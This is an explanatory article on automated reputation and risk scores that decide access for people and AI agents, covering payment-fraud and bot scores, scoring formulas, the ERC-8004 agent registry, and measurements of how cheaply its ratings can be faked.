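# Machine-to-machine reputation systems that decide what humans can access

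## How a machine's score comes to decide what a person can do

A machine-to-machine reputation system is software that scores the behaviour of a person, device or program and passes the score to other software, which then admits, limits or refuses that person or whoever is using the device or program. Lenders have used credit scores for decades. Many websites score each incoming request for signs of automation, and payment companies score card payments while the buyer waits. AI agents, programs that are given a goal and then browse, buy or negotiate by themselves, have begun to receive scores too, from security companies and from other agents. Usually no human looks at the score before it takes effect, and the person it affects may never learn that it exists.

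The scorer is whoever computes and issues a score, such as a credit bureau, a security company or another agent. The relying service is the shop, bank or website that reads the score and acts on it. The two are often separate companies, and the person affected may never have dealt with the scorer. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Loosemore (2026) takes the term from law in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, and adds that using it does not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when things go wrong.

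### From evidence to consequence

A score travels from a scorer to a person in five steps:

1. Evidence. The scorer collects traces of behaviour, such as loan repayments, cursor movements or past fraud reports about a card.
2. Score. A model or a formula turns the traces into a number or a grade.
3. Exchange. The scorer's software sends the result to the relying service's software.
4. Threshold. The relying service compares the result with a cut-off, the score at which its treatment changes.
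5. Consequence. The person gets in, or meets an extra check, a lower limit or a refusal.

A card payment goes through all five in moments. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, scores each payment from 0 to 99, using hundreds of factors and data from across the businesses it serves. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or more means high risk, and Stripe blocks such payments by default. Payments scoring 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through, though some businesses can review them by hand. The documentation includes a sample record for a payment that scored 92, which Stripe blocked without sending it to the card network. The record includes a one-line explanation addressed to the seller but not the buyer. Payments scoring 74 and 75 carry almost the same estimated risk, but Stripe by default blocks only the one scoring 75.

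The service relying on a score can usually change the cutoff at which a person loses access. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how businesses can change what they block, and a website that buys bot scores writes its own rule for using them. Responsibility is therefore split between the scorer, which supplies an estimate and a default, and the business, which decides whether to change that default. A small shop without fraud staff will probably leave it alone.

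Sometimes the service that relies on a score must also calculate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the contracts of one public registry for AI agents store feedback but do not compute an overall reputation. Two services reading the same records can therefore score the same agent differently.

### Risk and trust

Scores also differ in how long they last. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic between websites and their visitors, separates risk from trust. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* defines risk as the likelihood that a request or action is harmful, and describes it as often short-lived. Trust builds up over time and is based on reputation. In the paper's example, a doorbell rings repeatedly late at night. The ringing is alarming, and a fixed rule against it would keep the door shut, but the householder opens the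 door because the camera shows the best friend from next door.

A risk score, then, is an estimate that one request, payment or application is harmful or will go bad. A reputation score is a summary of past behaviour, built up over time and meant to predict future behaviour. The arithmetic of the second kind appears in *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, which updates an agent's standing after each assessment:

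new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × latest assessment

The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old score counts toward the new one. For example, if an agent has a standing of 0.9 and ρ is 0.9, one complete failure (an assessment of 0) lowers its standing to 0.81. It then needs about six perfect assessments in a row to return to 0.9. A high ρ makes scores change slowly, which protects a long good record from a single failure but also makes a bad record slow to repair. A newcomer has no old score to put into the formula, which is known as the cold start problem.

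Commercial products mix the two. Cloudflare classifies its monitoring of whole browsing sessions as trust, although a session may last only minutes. Its bot score fits neither definition well because it estimates whether software sent a request, and Lee and Elmore say that bots can be helpful and humans fraudulent. A website that blocks requests with low bot scores is therefore using automation as a proxy for harm.

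The vocabulary isn't settled in research either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents might hand tasks to each other, defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as the private threshold set by whoever hands over the task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. Cloudflare uses "trust" to mean something closer to the paper's "reputation". The paper's "trust" is the cut-off in the five steps above.

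### Three routes to a person

In the most familiar case, the score is based on the person's own history. A credit score summarises someone's borrowing for each lender they approach. Payment-fraud scores are similar. Although each one rates a single payment, it draws on the history of the card and email address used, which belong to a person.

Some systems score a device or an internet connection without needing to know whose it is. Cloudflare's bot score, for example, runs from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). The score affects whoever is using the connection, including people who share it with strangers.

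The newest route is through AI agents. The scorer rates the software, and whoever the agent acts for bears the consequences. DataDome's *Agent Trust Score* describes a number from 0 to 100 for every AI agent that sends traffic to a customer's site, based on how securely the agent can prove its identity, how much of its activity looks legitimate, and how well known it is. HUMAN Security, a competitor, sorts agents into high, medium and low trust. Cloudflare labels a verified agent an "intermediary" if a wide range of end users can operate it, and those users in effect share any score attached to the agent.

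A single purchase can involve every route. Suppose Ana asks an agent to find a washing machine for under $600 and pay for it in instalments. The agent picks a shop and opens its website.

How the shop treats an agent depends on how the agent connects. Loosemore writes that some agents run in the cloud and sign their requests, while others operate the customer's own browser, so the shop may receive the same cookies and device signals it would get from the customer. If Ana's agent uses her browser, the connection route applies and her request gets a bot score. A shop that follows the pattern in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* blocks requests that score 1 and sets a test for those that score 2 to 29. The agent may fail the test and give up, or Ana may have to take over and pass it. Lee and Elmore report that some traffic already shifts from human to agent and back within one visit.

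If the agent signs its requests, the shop can look up the agent's own rating. HUMAN Security says organisations often keep low-trust agents away from sensitive steps such as creating an account or entering card details. Ana's agent may be restricted even if she has done nothing wrong, because a rating can reflect what the agent did for other people. DataDome's score, for example, is based partly on how the agent has behaved across the company's whole network.

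To pay, the agent gives the shop a shared payment token, which stands in for Ana's payment method, hides her card number, and has a maximum amount and an expiry date. The shop may receive risk details with the token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* lists the likelihood of a fraudulent dispute, card testing (trying out card numbers to find valid ones), a stolen card, refusal by the card issuer, and use by a bot. Each comes with a recommendation to block or continue. The bot estimate is odd because software is supposed to be making the purchase. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Stripe says the signals help sellers distinguish agents with a real intention to buy from low-trust automated bots.

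Because Ana wants to pay in instalments, a lender must also decide whether Ana herself is likely to repay. Stripe is extending the tokens to Affirm and Klarna, which offer instalment plans, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*.

Any of these checks can stop the purchase. If three of them each independently stopped one honest customer in a hundred, about three in a hundred would be unable to buy their washing machine. Real checks share some of their evidence, so their mistakes probably overlap. Fewer people would then be blocked, but the same people would be blocked repeatedly. The agent may not be able to tell Ana much more than that the order did not go through.

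### Why services leave the decision to scores

The most obvious reason machines make these decisions is volume. Cloudflare puts bots at roughly 57% of web requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026). Cloudflare reports in *Introducing Precursor* that its Turnstile check, which websites place at login, signup and checkout, runs nearly 3 billion times a day. That is almost 35,000 checks a second. People could not make that many decisions, or make each one in the short time a buyer will wait for a payment page.

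The money at stake matters as much. Stripe reminds businesses that they are ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, including those that later turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose a shop pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100. Leaving fees aside, it earns $20 on an honest sale and loses $80 on a fraudulent one. If p is the probability of fraud, the shop can expect a profit only when 20 × (1 − p) is greater than 80 × p, or when p is below one in five. When p is just above one in five, the shop does better to refuse the order, even though nearly four out of five such buyers are honest. Those honest buyers are false positives, people whom a service wrongly treats as harmful. The shop refuses them because its margin is thin, even though its estimate of the fraud risk is sound.

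Services mostly do not know whom they are dealing with, because visitors to a website do not have to prove who they are and agents do not have to disclose that they are agents. Loosemore observes that a web scraper might be working for one user and an agent for thousands, and that the traffic alone may not reveal which. Today's bot defences also cannot tell whether a legitimate customer asked the software to cancel a contract. Without proof of identity or permission, the service relies on an estimate.

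The estimates do some good. Stripe says its scoring cut suspected fraud by 71% over five months for businesses taking payments through Affirm, Cash App, Klarna and PayPal. Stripe sells the service, and the figure doesn't show how much of the suspected fraud was real, but a reduction anywhere near that size would greatly help shops and the people whose accounts thieves would otherwise use. Scores can also widen access by letting a website treat visitors differently, where it would otherwise need blunter protections such as banning all automation or demanding identity documents from everyone. Cloudflare plans a queue that slows legitimate shopping agents without shutting them out, and Tomašev and colleagues propose spending caps and closer oversight for agents with little standing, with more freedom as they earn it.

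A reputation score lets a system quickly accept or reject a stranger on partial evidence, which makes it both useful and dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent whose reputation is unfairly damaged because it faithfully carried out a malicious instruction. If many people use that agent, the damage also affects users who had nothing to do with the instruction.

### What is in use and what is only planned

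Automated decisions based on credit scores, payment-fraud scores and bot scores are common. Scores also move between companies. Businesses already use Stripe's risk signals for payments that Stripe does not process. Stripe also supplies risk scores to card issuers through its *Issuing Signals API (Preview)*.

The agent route is at an early stage. DataDome and HUMAN Security offer agent ratings, and DataDome counted nearly 8 billion requests from AI agents on its network in the first two months of 2026, though that figure doesn't measure purchases. Loosemore, writing in August 2026, found agents transacting and paying autonomously only "at the margins". Stripe already processes agent payments with its shared tokens, which Etsy and Urban Outfitters use, but Stripe's documentation still marks the feature as a private preview. There are also registries in which agents rate one another. *AgentValve*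 (Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose contracts have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

Forecasts are a poor guide to how fast this will grow. In April 2026, the payments company Ant International cited a forecast of about $28 billion for the agent-commerce market in 2030. In September, Ant International (2026) cited a forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce for the same year. The two forecasts may well measure different things, but they differ by a factor of more than 100.

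Payment networks plan to recognise a common agent reputation but do not yet do so. The September release announced that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa had begun work on common trust signals for agents. Each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or business, and each network would still make its own decisions. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, has published a draft framework for agent payments for public review and says only that it "may consider" a way to identify the agents. The harsher automatic penalties are also still proposals. In *Skillsets on the Chain*, an agent whose standing falls below a second threshold can have its cryptographic key blacklisted. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's active permissions throughout a chain of delegated tasks after a sudden drop in its reputation.

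Many agents are refused today with no score visibly involved. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Shopify welcomed the same agent. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, attributes the split to business models, because retailers like Amazon want human shoppers to keep seeing their advertisements. Retailers were still divided in November, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). If Ana's agent had been Muse and her chosen shop Amazon, Amazon would have blocked the purchase, and a better rating would probably not have changed that.

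## How AI agents compute and exchange ratings

A system that uses ratings to decide whether an agent gets in needs a way to collect them and combine them into one number. According to *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), early rating systems for web services stayed prototypes because too few users rated anything. Agents, however, can rate every job they take part in. The paper describes Cairn, a service that agents consult before they use a tool or another agent, and report to afterwards. Its add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code passes searches and tool calls to a small AI model, which reads an excerpt of the result and grades it from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) against written descriptions. Each rating has a weight of 1 if the rater used the tool directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

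These machine-written grades are at least repeatable. Chard and colleagues had one model grade 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and had another model regrade 3,306 of them. The two models' grades agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85, though less so for middling comments. An agent's average grade had almost no relation to its popularity points on Moltbook. Two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. Judging a comment is also easier than judging whether an agent did a job well.

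### From many ratings to one number

A plain average doesn't account for how many ratings an agent has. An agent with a single rating of 100 ranks above an agent with 500 ratings averaging 97, although most people would rather hire the second.

One fix is to scale the success rate by the amount of work. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) gives an agent up to 600 points for its paid transactions over the past 90 days, with full credit only for agents that have at least 50. An agent with one flawless transaction gets 12 points, while an agent with 38 successes in 40 transactions gets 456. This prevents an agent from scoring high after a few lucky successes, but it also limits the score of an agent that does excellent work for a few clients. Ten perfect transactions in 90 days earn only 120 points.

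The Beta formula handles small numbers more gently. It goes back to Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. For an agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula starts every agent with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. This follows from treating the agent's success rate as unknown, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before any evidence. After r good and s bad outcomes, the likely values of that rate follow a curve called a Beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean.

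One way to rate an agent is to add one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one to its record, then calculate the share of outcomes that are good. An agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, slightly below its raw success rate of 0.8. With 80 good and 20 bad, it would score 0.79, because the imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate. A newcomer scores 1/2. An agent with one good outcome and no bad ones scores 0.67, so it ranks below the agent with 8 out of 10, although a plain average would rank it first.

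A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, though. It can belong to a newcomer or to an agent that has failed 50 times out of 100. Cairn therefore reports a confidence value beside each score and pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5. If n is the number of outcomes:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

final score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

The agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones has a confidence of 0.77 and a final score of 0.69. The newcomer has a confidence of 0, and the agent that failed half its jobs has a confidence of 0.97.

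Cairn also halves the weight of each rating every three days. If the agent with a score of 0.69 receives no new ratings, its score drops to about 0.63 after three days and is almost back to 0.5 after a month. This suits online tools that can break from one week to the next, and it lets a bad record lapse. But an agent that shops for one household a few times a year would look like a newcomer each time.

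In simulations with honest raters, the final scores of unreliable agents differed by an average of 0.017 from the share of questions those agents answered correctly. A Cairn score of 0.8 can therefore mean that an agent is right about eight times in ten, provided the raters are honest and still active.

### Counting a rating by who gave it

Both the average and the Beta formula can give a stranger's rating the same weight as an established agent's. Propagated trust gives a rating more weight when the rater is itself well rated. Each agent's score then depends on other agents' scores, which a computer can calculate by repetition. Every agent starts with the same score and passes it on to the agents it endorses, and the process repeats until the scores settle. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, works this way. EigenTrust applied the same idea to file-sharing networks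 in 2003.

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, adapts PageRank to AI agents and sets out the original formula:

r = α Mᵀ r + (1 − α) v

Here r lists every agent's score, M records how each agent divides its endorsements, and v gives every agent the same small basic share. The constant α, usually 0.85, sets how much of a score comes from endorsements.

Take three agents. A endorses B, B endorses C, and C endorses B. Nobody endorses A. With α at 0.85, the basic share is 0.15 divided by three, or 0.05, so:

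A = 0.05

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + C)

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × B

The scores settle at 0.05 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.46 for C. B has two endorsements and C has only one, but their scores are close because C's endorsement comes from B. An endorsement from B adds 0.41 to a score, while one from A adds 0.04.

B and C have also endorsed each other. The result would be the same whether they are the two best agents in the network or a pair trading favours, and cheats can exploit this.

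The scores also add up to 1, so they rank the agents without showing whether any of them is good. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) makes this objection to propagated trust in general, since a buyer wants an honest seller, not just the most trusted one in a dishonest pool. According to the same paper, most such systems also ignore negative feedback. A shop deciding which agents to admit can sensibly refuse those with a Beta score under 0.6, but it can't use a fixed cutoff like that with raw PageRank scores, because they shrink as the network grows. In a network of a thousand agents, even an excellent one may score 0.01.

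TrustFlow replaces the single score with a list of numbers (384 in the tests) that represents what an agent is good at, so an endorsement for medical work mainly raises the agent's standing in medicine. It also counts a job that one agent paid another to do three times as much as an unpaid one, and an encrypted exchange that the scorer can't read 0.3 times as much as a readable one.

Reports of bad behaviour can lower an agent's score. In a test with only 50 agents, Seliuchenko correctly flagged two malicious ones, which lost 60% to 66% of their reputation, and the ranking of the legitimate agents didn't change. This shows that the calculation works when the reports are true, but the test didn't address how a real marketplace would identify true reports.

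### ERC-8004, a public record of ratings

Agents already have common ways to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Neither protocol establishes whether another agent can be trusted. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) notes that A2A assumes the two agents trust each other, which is reasonable inside one company but much less so between strangers.

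Their proposal adds a public record of identities and ratings on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and add to but nobody can quietly edit. Its authors came from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Singh (2026). The design has three registries, which come into play at different points in a job:

1. The owner enters the agent in the identity registry. The agent gets a number and a file that describes what it does and where other agents can reach it.
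2. A prospective client reads the file, looks up the agent's feedback in the reputation registry and decides whether to hire it.
3. The agents do the work and settle the payment elsewhere, for example over A2A and a payment protocol called x402.
4. The client writes a feedback record to the reputation registry.
5. An independent checker can enter a verdict on the work in the validation registry, for instance after redoing the job with its own money at stake.

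Validation, the last step, is the only one that checks the work independently, and it is the least developed. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on the main networks by May 13, 2026. Without it, ratings depend entirely on clients' opinions.

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The registry records feedback under the agent's number, so a buyer presumably gets the agent's reputation along with the token, even if the buyer then runs different software under that identity.

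A feedback record identifies the agent and gives the client's blockchain address, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026). Its main content is a number stored with its decimal places, so 9950 with two decimals means 99.5. Up to two tags describe what the number measures, such as quality, speed or cost. The client can also link to a longer file, which can include details of the task and proof of payment. Because these are optional, a record need not show that the client ever hired the agent.

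Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone with a blockchain wallet can record a rating of an agent, except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has approved. An older version fixed the scale at 0 to 100 and required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The deployed version has neither rule. Requiring permission would have kept out some junk ratings, but it would also have let agents choose their reviewers. Removing the requirement takes away that control but makes it easier to mount a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. According to the older version, signed permission only partly solved this problem.

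Only the client that gave a rating can revoke it. The registry then flags the record as revoked but leaves it in place, because blockchains are built to keep entries and the designers wanted a trail that outsiders could audit. If clients could delete ratings, an agent could secretly pay an unhappy client to remove a complaint. Quicknode leaves revoked ratings out of its average but lowers an agent's reliability score if many of its ratings have been revoked. That can hurt an agent even when a client revoked a rating because it had rated the wrong agent. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, so an agent could, for example, show that it had paid a refund.

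#### Why the reader has to do the sums

The registry has a function that averages ratings, but the caller must list which raters to include and can limit the average to one tag. The designers left these choices to the caller because fake raters could easily flood an average over all raters, and because the ratings measure different things. Some are scores out of 100, and others are yes-or-no answers, response times or dollars of revenue.

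Suppose an agent has ratings of 90 and 80 from two clients that a shop knows, and five ratings of 100 from strangers. All seven ratings average about 96, but the two from known clients average 85. If the shop requires an average of 90, whether it admits the agent depends on whose ratings it counts.

Tags don't fully solve the problem of mixed units. On Ethereum, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found 19 records tagged "review" whose scores had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one chain also didn't correlate with scores on another. The designers expected a layer of specialist services to rate the raters, but according to the same study, no such layer exists yet.

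Companies sell ready-made scores. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives 50% of the weight to the average rating, 20% to how many different clients gave the ratings, 15% to how few ratings clients have revoked, and 15% to independent validation. On networks without a validation registry, the formula redistributes that last 15% among the other three parts.

Suppose an agent has ten ratings averaging 90 from five clients, with no revoked ratings and no validations. It scores 82 on a network without a validation registry but 70 on a network with one, where the missing validations count as zero. A shop with a threshold of 75 would therefore treat the agent differently on the two networks, even though its work is the same.

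Units can still distort a score even though Quicknode counts only certain tags and discards values outside 0 to 100, because response time is one of the accepted tags. If a client records a response time of 40 milliseconds as 40, the formula treats it as a mediocre rating, and a faster response would score lower. Unlike most organizations that score people, Quicknode lets anyone check for such problems, because it publishes the whole formula and scores can be recalculated from the public records.

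Software can buy these scores without human involvement. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* charges per request and requires no account. Graph Advocate's *Agent reputation score* offers a number from 0 to 100 that an agent can look up before paying another agent. Nookplot, a platform for agents, lets its agents copy the scores they earned there into the ERC-8004 registry, where another scorer could average them with individual clients' ratings. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes adding a standard risk score.

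*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the ERC-8004 registries held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 feedback records across three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file that listed a service. Much of the feedback showed signs of manipulation. OB-David studied the Ethereum records up to June 9 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that agents rarely rated other agents. Most raters were ordinary wallets, which could belong to people or to unregistered software.

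### From a score to a permission

A service that has obtained a score still has to decide what the score allows. Several proposals for how to do this are Internet-Drafts, documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one. An individual draft is not a standard, and it expires after six months unless the author renews or replaces it. Stone's draft reached its expiry date in September 2026.

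Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, ties an agent's spending directly to its score. A central "trust authority" would calculate the score from five equally weighted parts: whether it has verified the agent's code, how many past payments went through without trouble, how consistent the agent's behaviour is, how long it has been active, and how few anomalies it has shown. Bonuses and penalties then move the total up or down. The result sets these limits:

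| Score | Level | Limit per day | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | L0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20–39 | L1 | $50 | $10 |
| 40–59 | L2 | $500 | $100 |
| 60–79 | L3 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 80–100 | L4 | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Under these rules, Ana's agent would need a score of at least 60 to buy a washing machine for just under $600. A new agent would also have to wait at least three weeks, however well it behaved and however much money Ana had, because the draft requires 7 days at L1 and 14 days at L2 before promotion.

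The waiting periods are meant to stop a fraudster from quickly building up a score with many small honest payments and then making one large fraudulent one. Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker could still reach the top level in about two months.

Some of the penalties could easily hit honest agents. A successful payment adds half a point, while a failed identity check deducts ten, so an agent needs 20 successful payments to make up for one failed check. The agent named in the check loses the points, even if someone else was trying to impersonate it. Three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the limit count as "probing" and trigger an immediate block, so an L2 agent that quickly buys three $90 items for a birthday would be blocked. The draft also describes the 30-point deduction for 90 days of inactivity as effectively a drop to L0, but an agent with 80 points would fall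 to 50, which is L2.

Stone's proposal uses the score to decide how much of a payment stays in escrow, held by a third party until the agent delivers. If a buyer pays $1,000 and the agent has no record, the full amount stays in escrow. If the agent has a score of 760 out of 1,000, only $392 does, and the agent can collect the other $608 immediately. A good reputation therefore lets the agent get paid sooner and shifts some of the risk to the buyer. The scheme is milder than a spending limit of $0 because an unknown agent can still get work.

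*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a rating system modelled on credit bureaus. Several competing scorers would collect evidence about agents and issue signed scores from 0 to 1, and each could use its own secret formula. The draft standardises the information sent with each score: who issued it, when, and for which agent. It recommends that services reject scores more than 30 seconds old for purchases, but accept scores up to 24 hours old when an agent is only reading something. Hood invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to take part. The scheme also allows for ratings from other agents, but the draft leaves the method for collecting them to later work.

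Hood would let each service choose its own score threshold, as lenders do with credit scores. Services could then use their own judgement, but an agent's owner couldn't tell from the score alone which services would accept the agent.

Some software already uses scores to deny agents access. TrustAgent is a package that developers can put in front of a website's programming interface (the part that other software uses). It first rejects agents that have no link to a verified human identity. It then looks up the agent's ERC-8004 score and rejects the agent if the score is below a minimum the developer can set. Agents that pass can make 50 requests an hour with a score under 20, 100 with a score of at least 20, 500 with at least 50, and 1,000 with at least 80. The project's description doesn't include the number of sites that use it.

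A new agent's starting score affects what it can do. Quicknode gives a new agent 0, the Beta formula gives it 0.5, and Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60. A site using TrustAgent's allowances would let the agent make 50 requests an hour with Quicknode's score and 500 with the Beta score. Under Sharif's limits, it could spend nothing with a score of 0 and up to $100 per payment with a score of 50. Neither starting score reflects anything the agent has done. Quicknode attaches a warning to ignore scores based on fewer than five interactions, but software that reads only the score will miss it.

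Minimum scores can also make the scores less accurate. In one of Cairn's simulations, agents sent work only to others above a minimum score and a minimum confidence. The system then almost stopped identifying liars, because agents that got no work got no ratings. Its detection score was 0.07, compared with 1.00 (perfect) when agents chose partners at random. For the same reason, honest agents with an undeserved bad rating would be unable to improve it.

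*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes letting reputation decide which data and tools an agent can reach, with a separate record for each type of work. In its example, one agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs, with a 92% success rate. Another has done only 50 such jobs but has also completed 30 security audits, 85% of which human experts judged successful. Separate records would direct a security audit to the second agent, whereas a single overall score would probably favor the first because it has done more jobs. An agent without the relevant record could put up a deposit, which it would lose if it did the job badly. This would help newcomers get started, though it would be easier for those with rich owners.

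Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent's freedom depends on the task as well as on how much trust the agent has earned. They want tighter control over irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a trade, than over drafting the email. They would also require more trust when the result is hard to check. Under this approach, Ana's agent could compare washing machines with almost no track record, and would need a good record only to pay for one.

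## How easily agent ratings are faked

Spending limits and access rules based on a score protect people only if agents earn their scores. One way to fake a good score is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to post ratings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this with teams who post fake product reviews on shopping sites. It also cites security researchers who could connect the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human principals, or roughly 88 agents each on average. Running that many agents isn't fraud, but it means a service can't assume that each rater represents a different person.

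The fullest measurements come from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch to May 13, 2026. These are its main figures:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
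| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never had a description file. The same stock description of a "multi-chain trading agent" appears on 49,187 agents, more than a quarter of all registrations. Declaring a service in a file doesn't prove that the service exists.

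The study sets four conditions for relying on an average rating, and the registries' ratings meet none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must reflect a real interaction between the rater and the agent. Moving the average must cost more than a cheater could gain from it.

An agent's average rating can mislead even when nobody cheats, because it can combine values recorded on different scales. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded an agent's revenue. An agent with two ratings of 60 and a revenue record of 1,600 would average 573. Yes-or-no records can instead pull an average down. Raters on Base left 957 records tagged "miner-vouch", all with the value 1, apparently meaning yes. An agent with one rating of 90 and one such endorsement would average 45.5.

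### What it takes to move an average

The registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one extreme rating can move a simple average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. A scorer can easily prevent this by discarding values outside 0 to 100, as Quicknode does.

Capping the values doesn't solve the problem, because a cheat can leave several ratings of 100 instead. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach a threshold τ is:

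k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

If a shop requires an average rating of 90, an agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 would need 10 extra ratings of 100, according to the formula (10 × 10 / 10). Its 20 ratings would then total 1,800, for an average of 90. The extra ratings would cost less than three cents in total at the median cost on Base, and 55 cents on Ethereum.

Most agents need only a few fake ratings to reach a high average, because they have few existing ratings to outweigh. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs only one rating of 100 to average 90. Counting only tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, the study found that the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one perfect rating, and that 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Raising the threshold to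 95 doesn't help much, since more than 60% could still reach it with five.

A rival can use the same weakness to ruin a good reputation, and this takes even fewer ratings. If an agent has 10 ratings averaging 95, one rating of 0 lowers its average to 86. Raising another agent's average from 85 to 90, also starting from 10 ratings, takes five ratings of 100. With a threshold of 90, it takes nine ratings of 100 to offset one 0, because the 0 is 90 points below the threshold and each 100 is only 10 points above it. The agent can reply to the bad rating, but software that reads only the average will ignore the reply.

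A median is harder to move than an average because a cheat has to supply about half of all the ratings. But if an agent has only two ratings, a few fake ones are enough.

To estimate what a cheat could gain, the study looked at payments to agents on Base. Among agents whose payments it could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. These amounts are small. The more serious problem is that the cost of a rating doesn't rise with the money at stake, so faking one for an agent that handles thousands of dollars would still cost a fraction of a cent.

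### Ratings without a customer

Almost no ratings come with evidence that the rater used the agent. Some raters may have been real customers who didn't attach proof, so the study also checked whether each rater had ever sent USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, on Base using the form of transfer that the x402 payment protocol uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

This test counts a payment to anyone, not just the rated agent, so it could overstate how many raters were customers. But it would miss customers who paid by other means or used a free service. It shows that x402 payments in USDC can't account for most of the ratings. It doesn't show that most raters never dealt with the agent.

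The registry bans owners from rating their own agents, but this does little to stop them because the ban works by comparing wallet addresses, and a person can have any number of those.

### Following the money behind the reviewers

The study looked for reviewers who might be the same person by tracing where their wallets got their money. A new wallet normally can't leave a rating until someone sends it currency to pay the transaction fee. The study identified the first sender to each reviewer's wallet, then the first sender to that sender, and so on, and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same origin. It also linked wallets on different blockchains if the same address had funded them first.

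This test can flag innocent people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could look like one operator. The study excludes smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders but describes no such exclusion for exchanges. A platform that gives its users a little money for fees could cause the same mistake.

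The test can also miss cheats whose wallets have no common source of funds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes attackers who take over other people's agents, and those agents would have separate funding histories.

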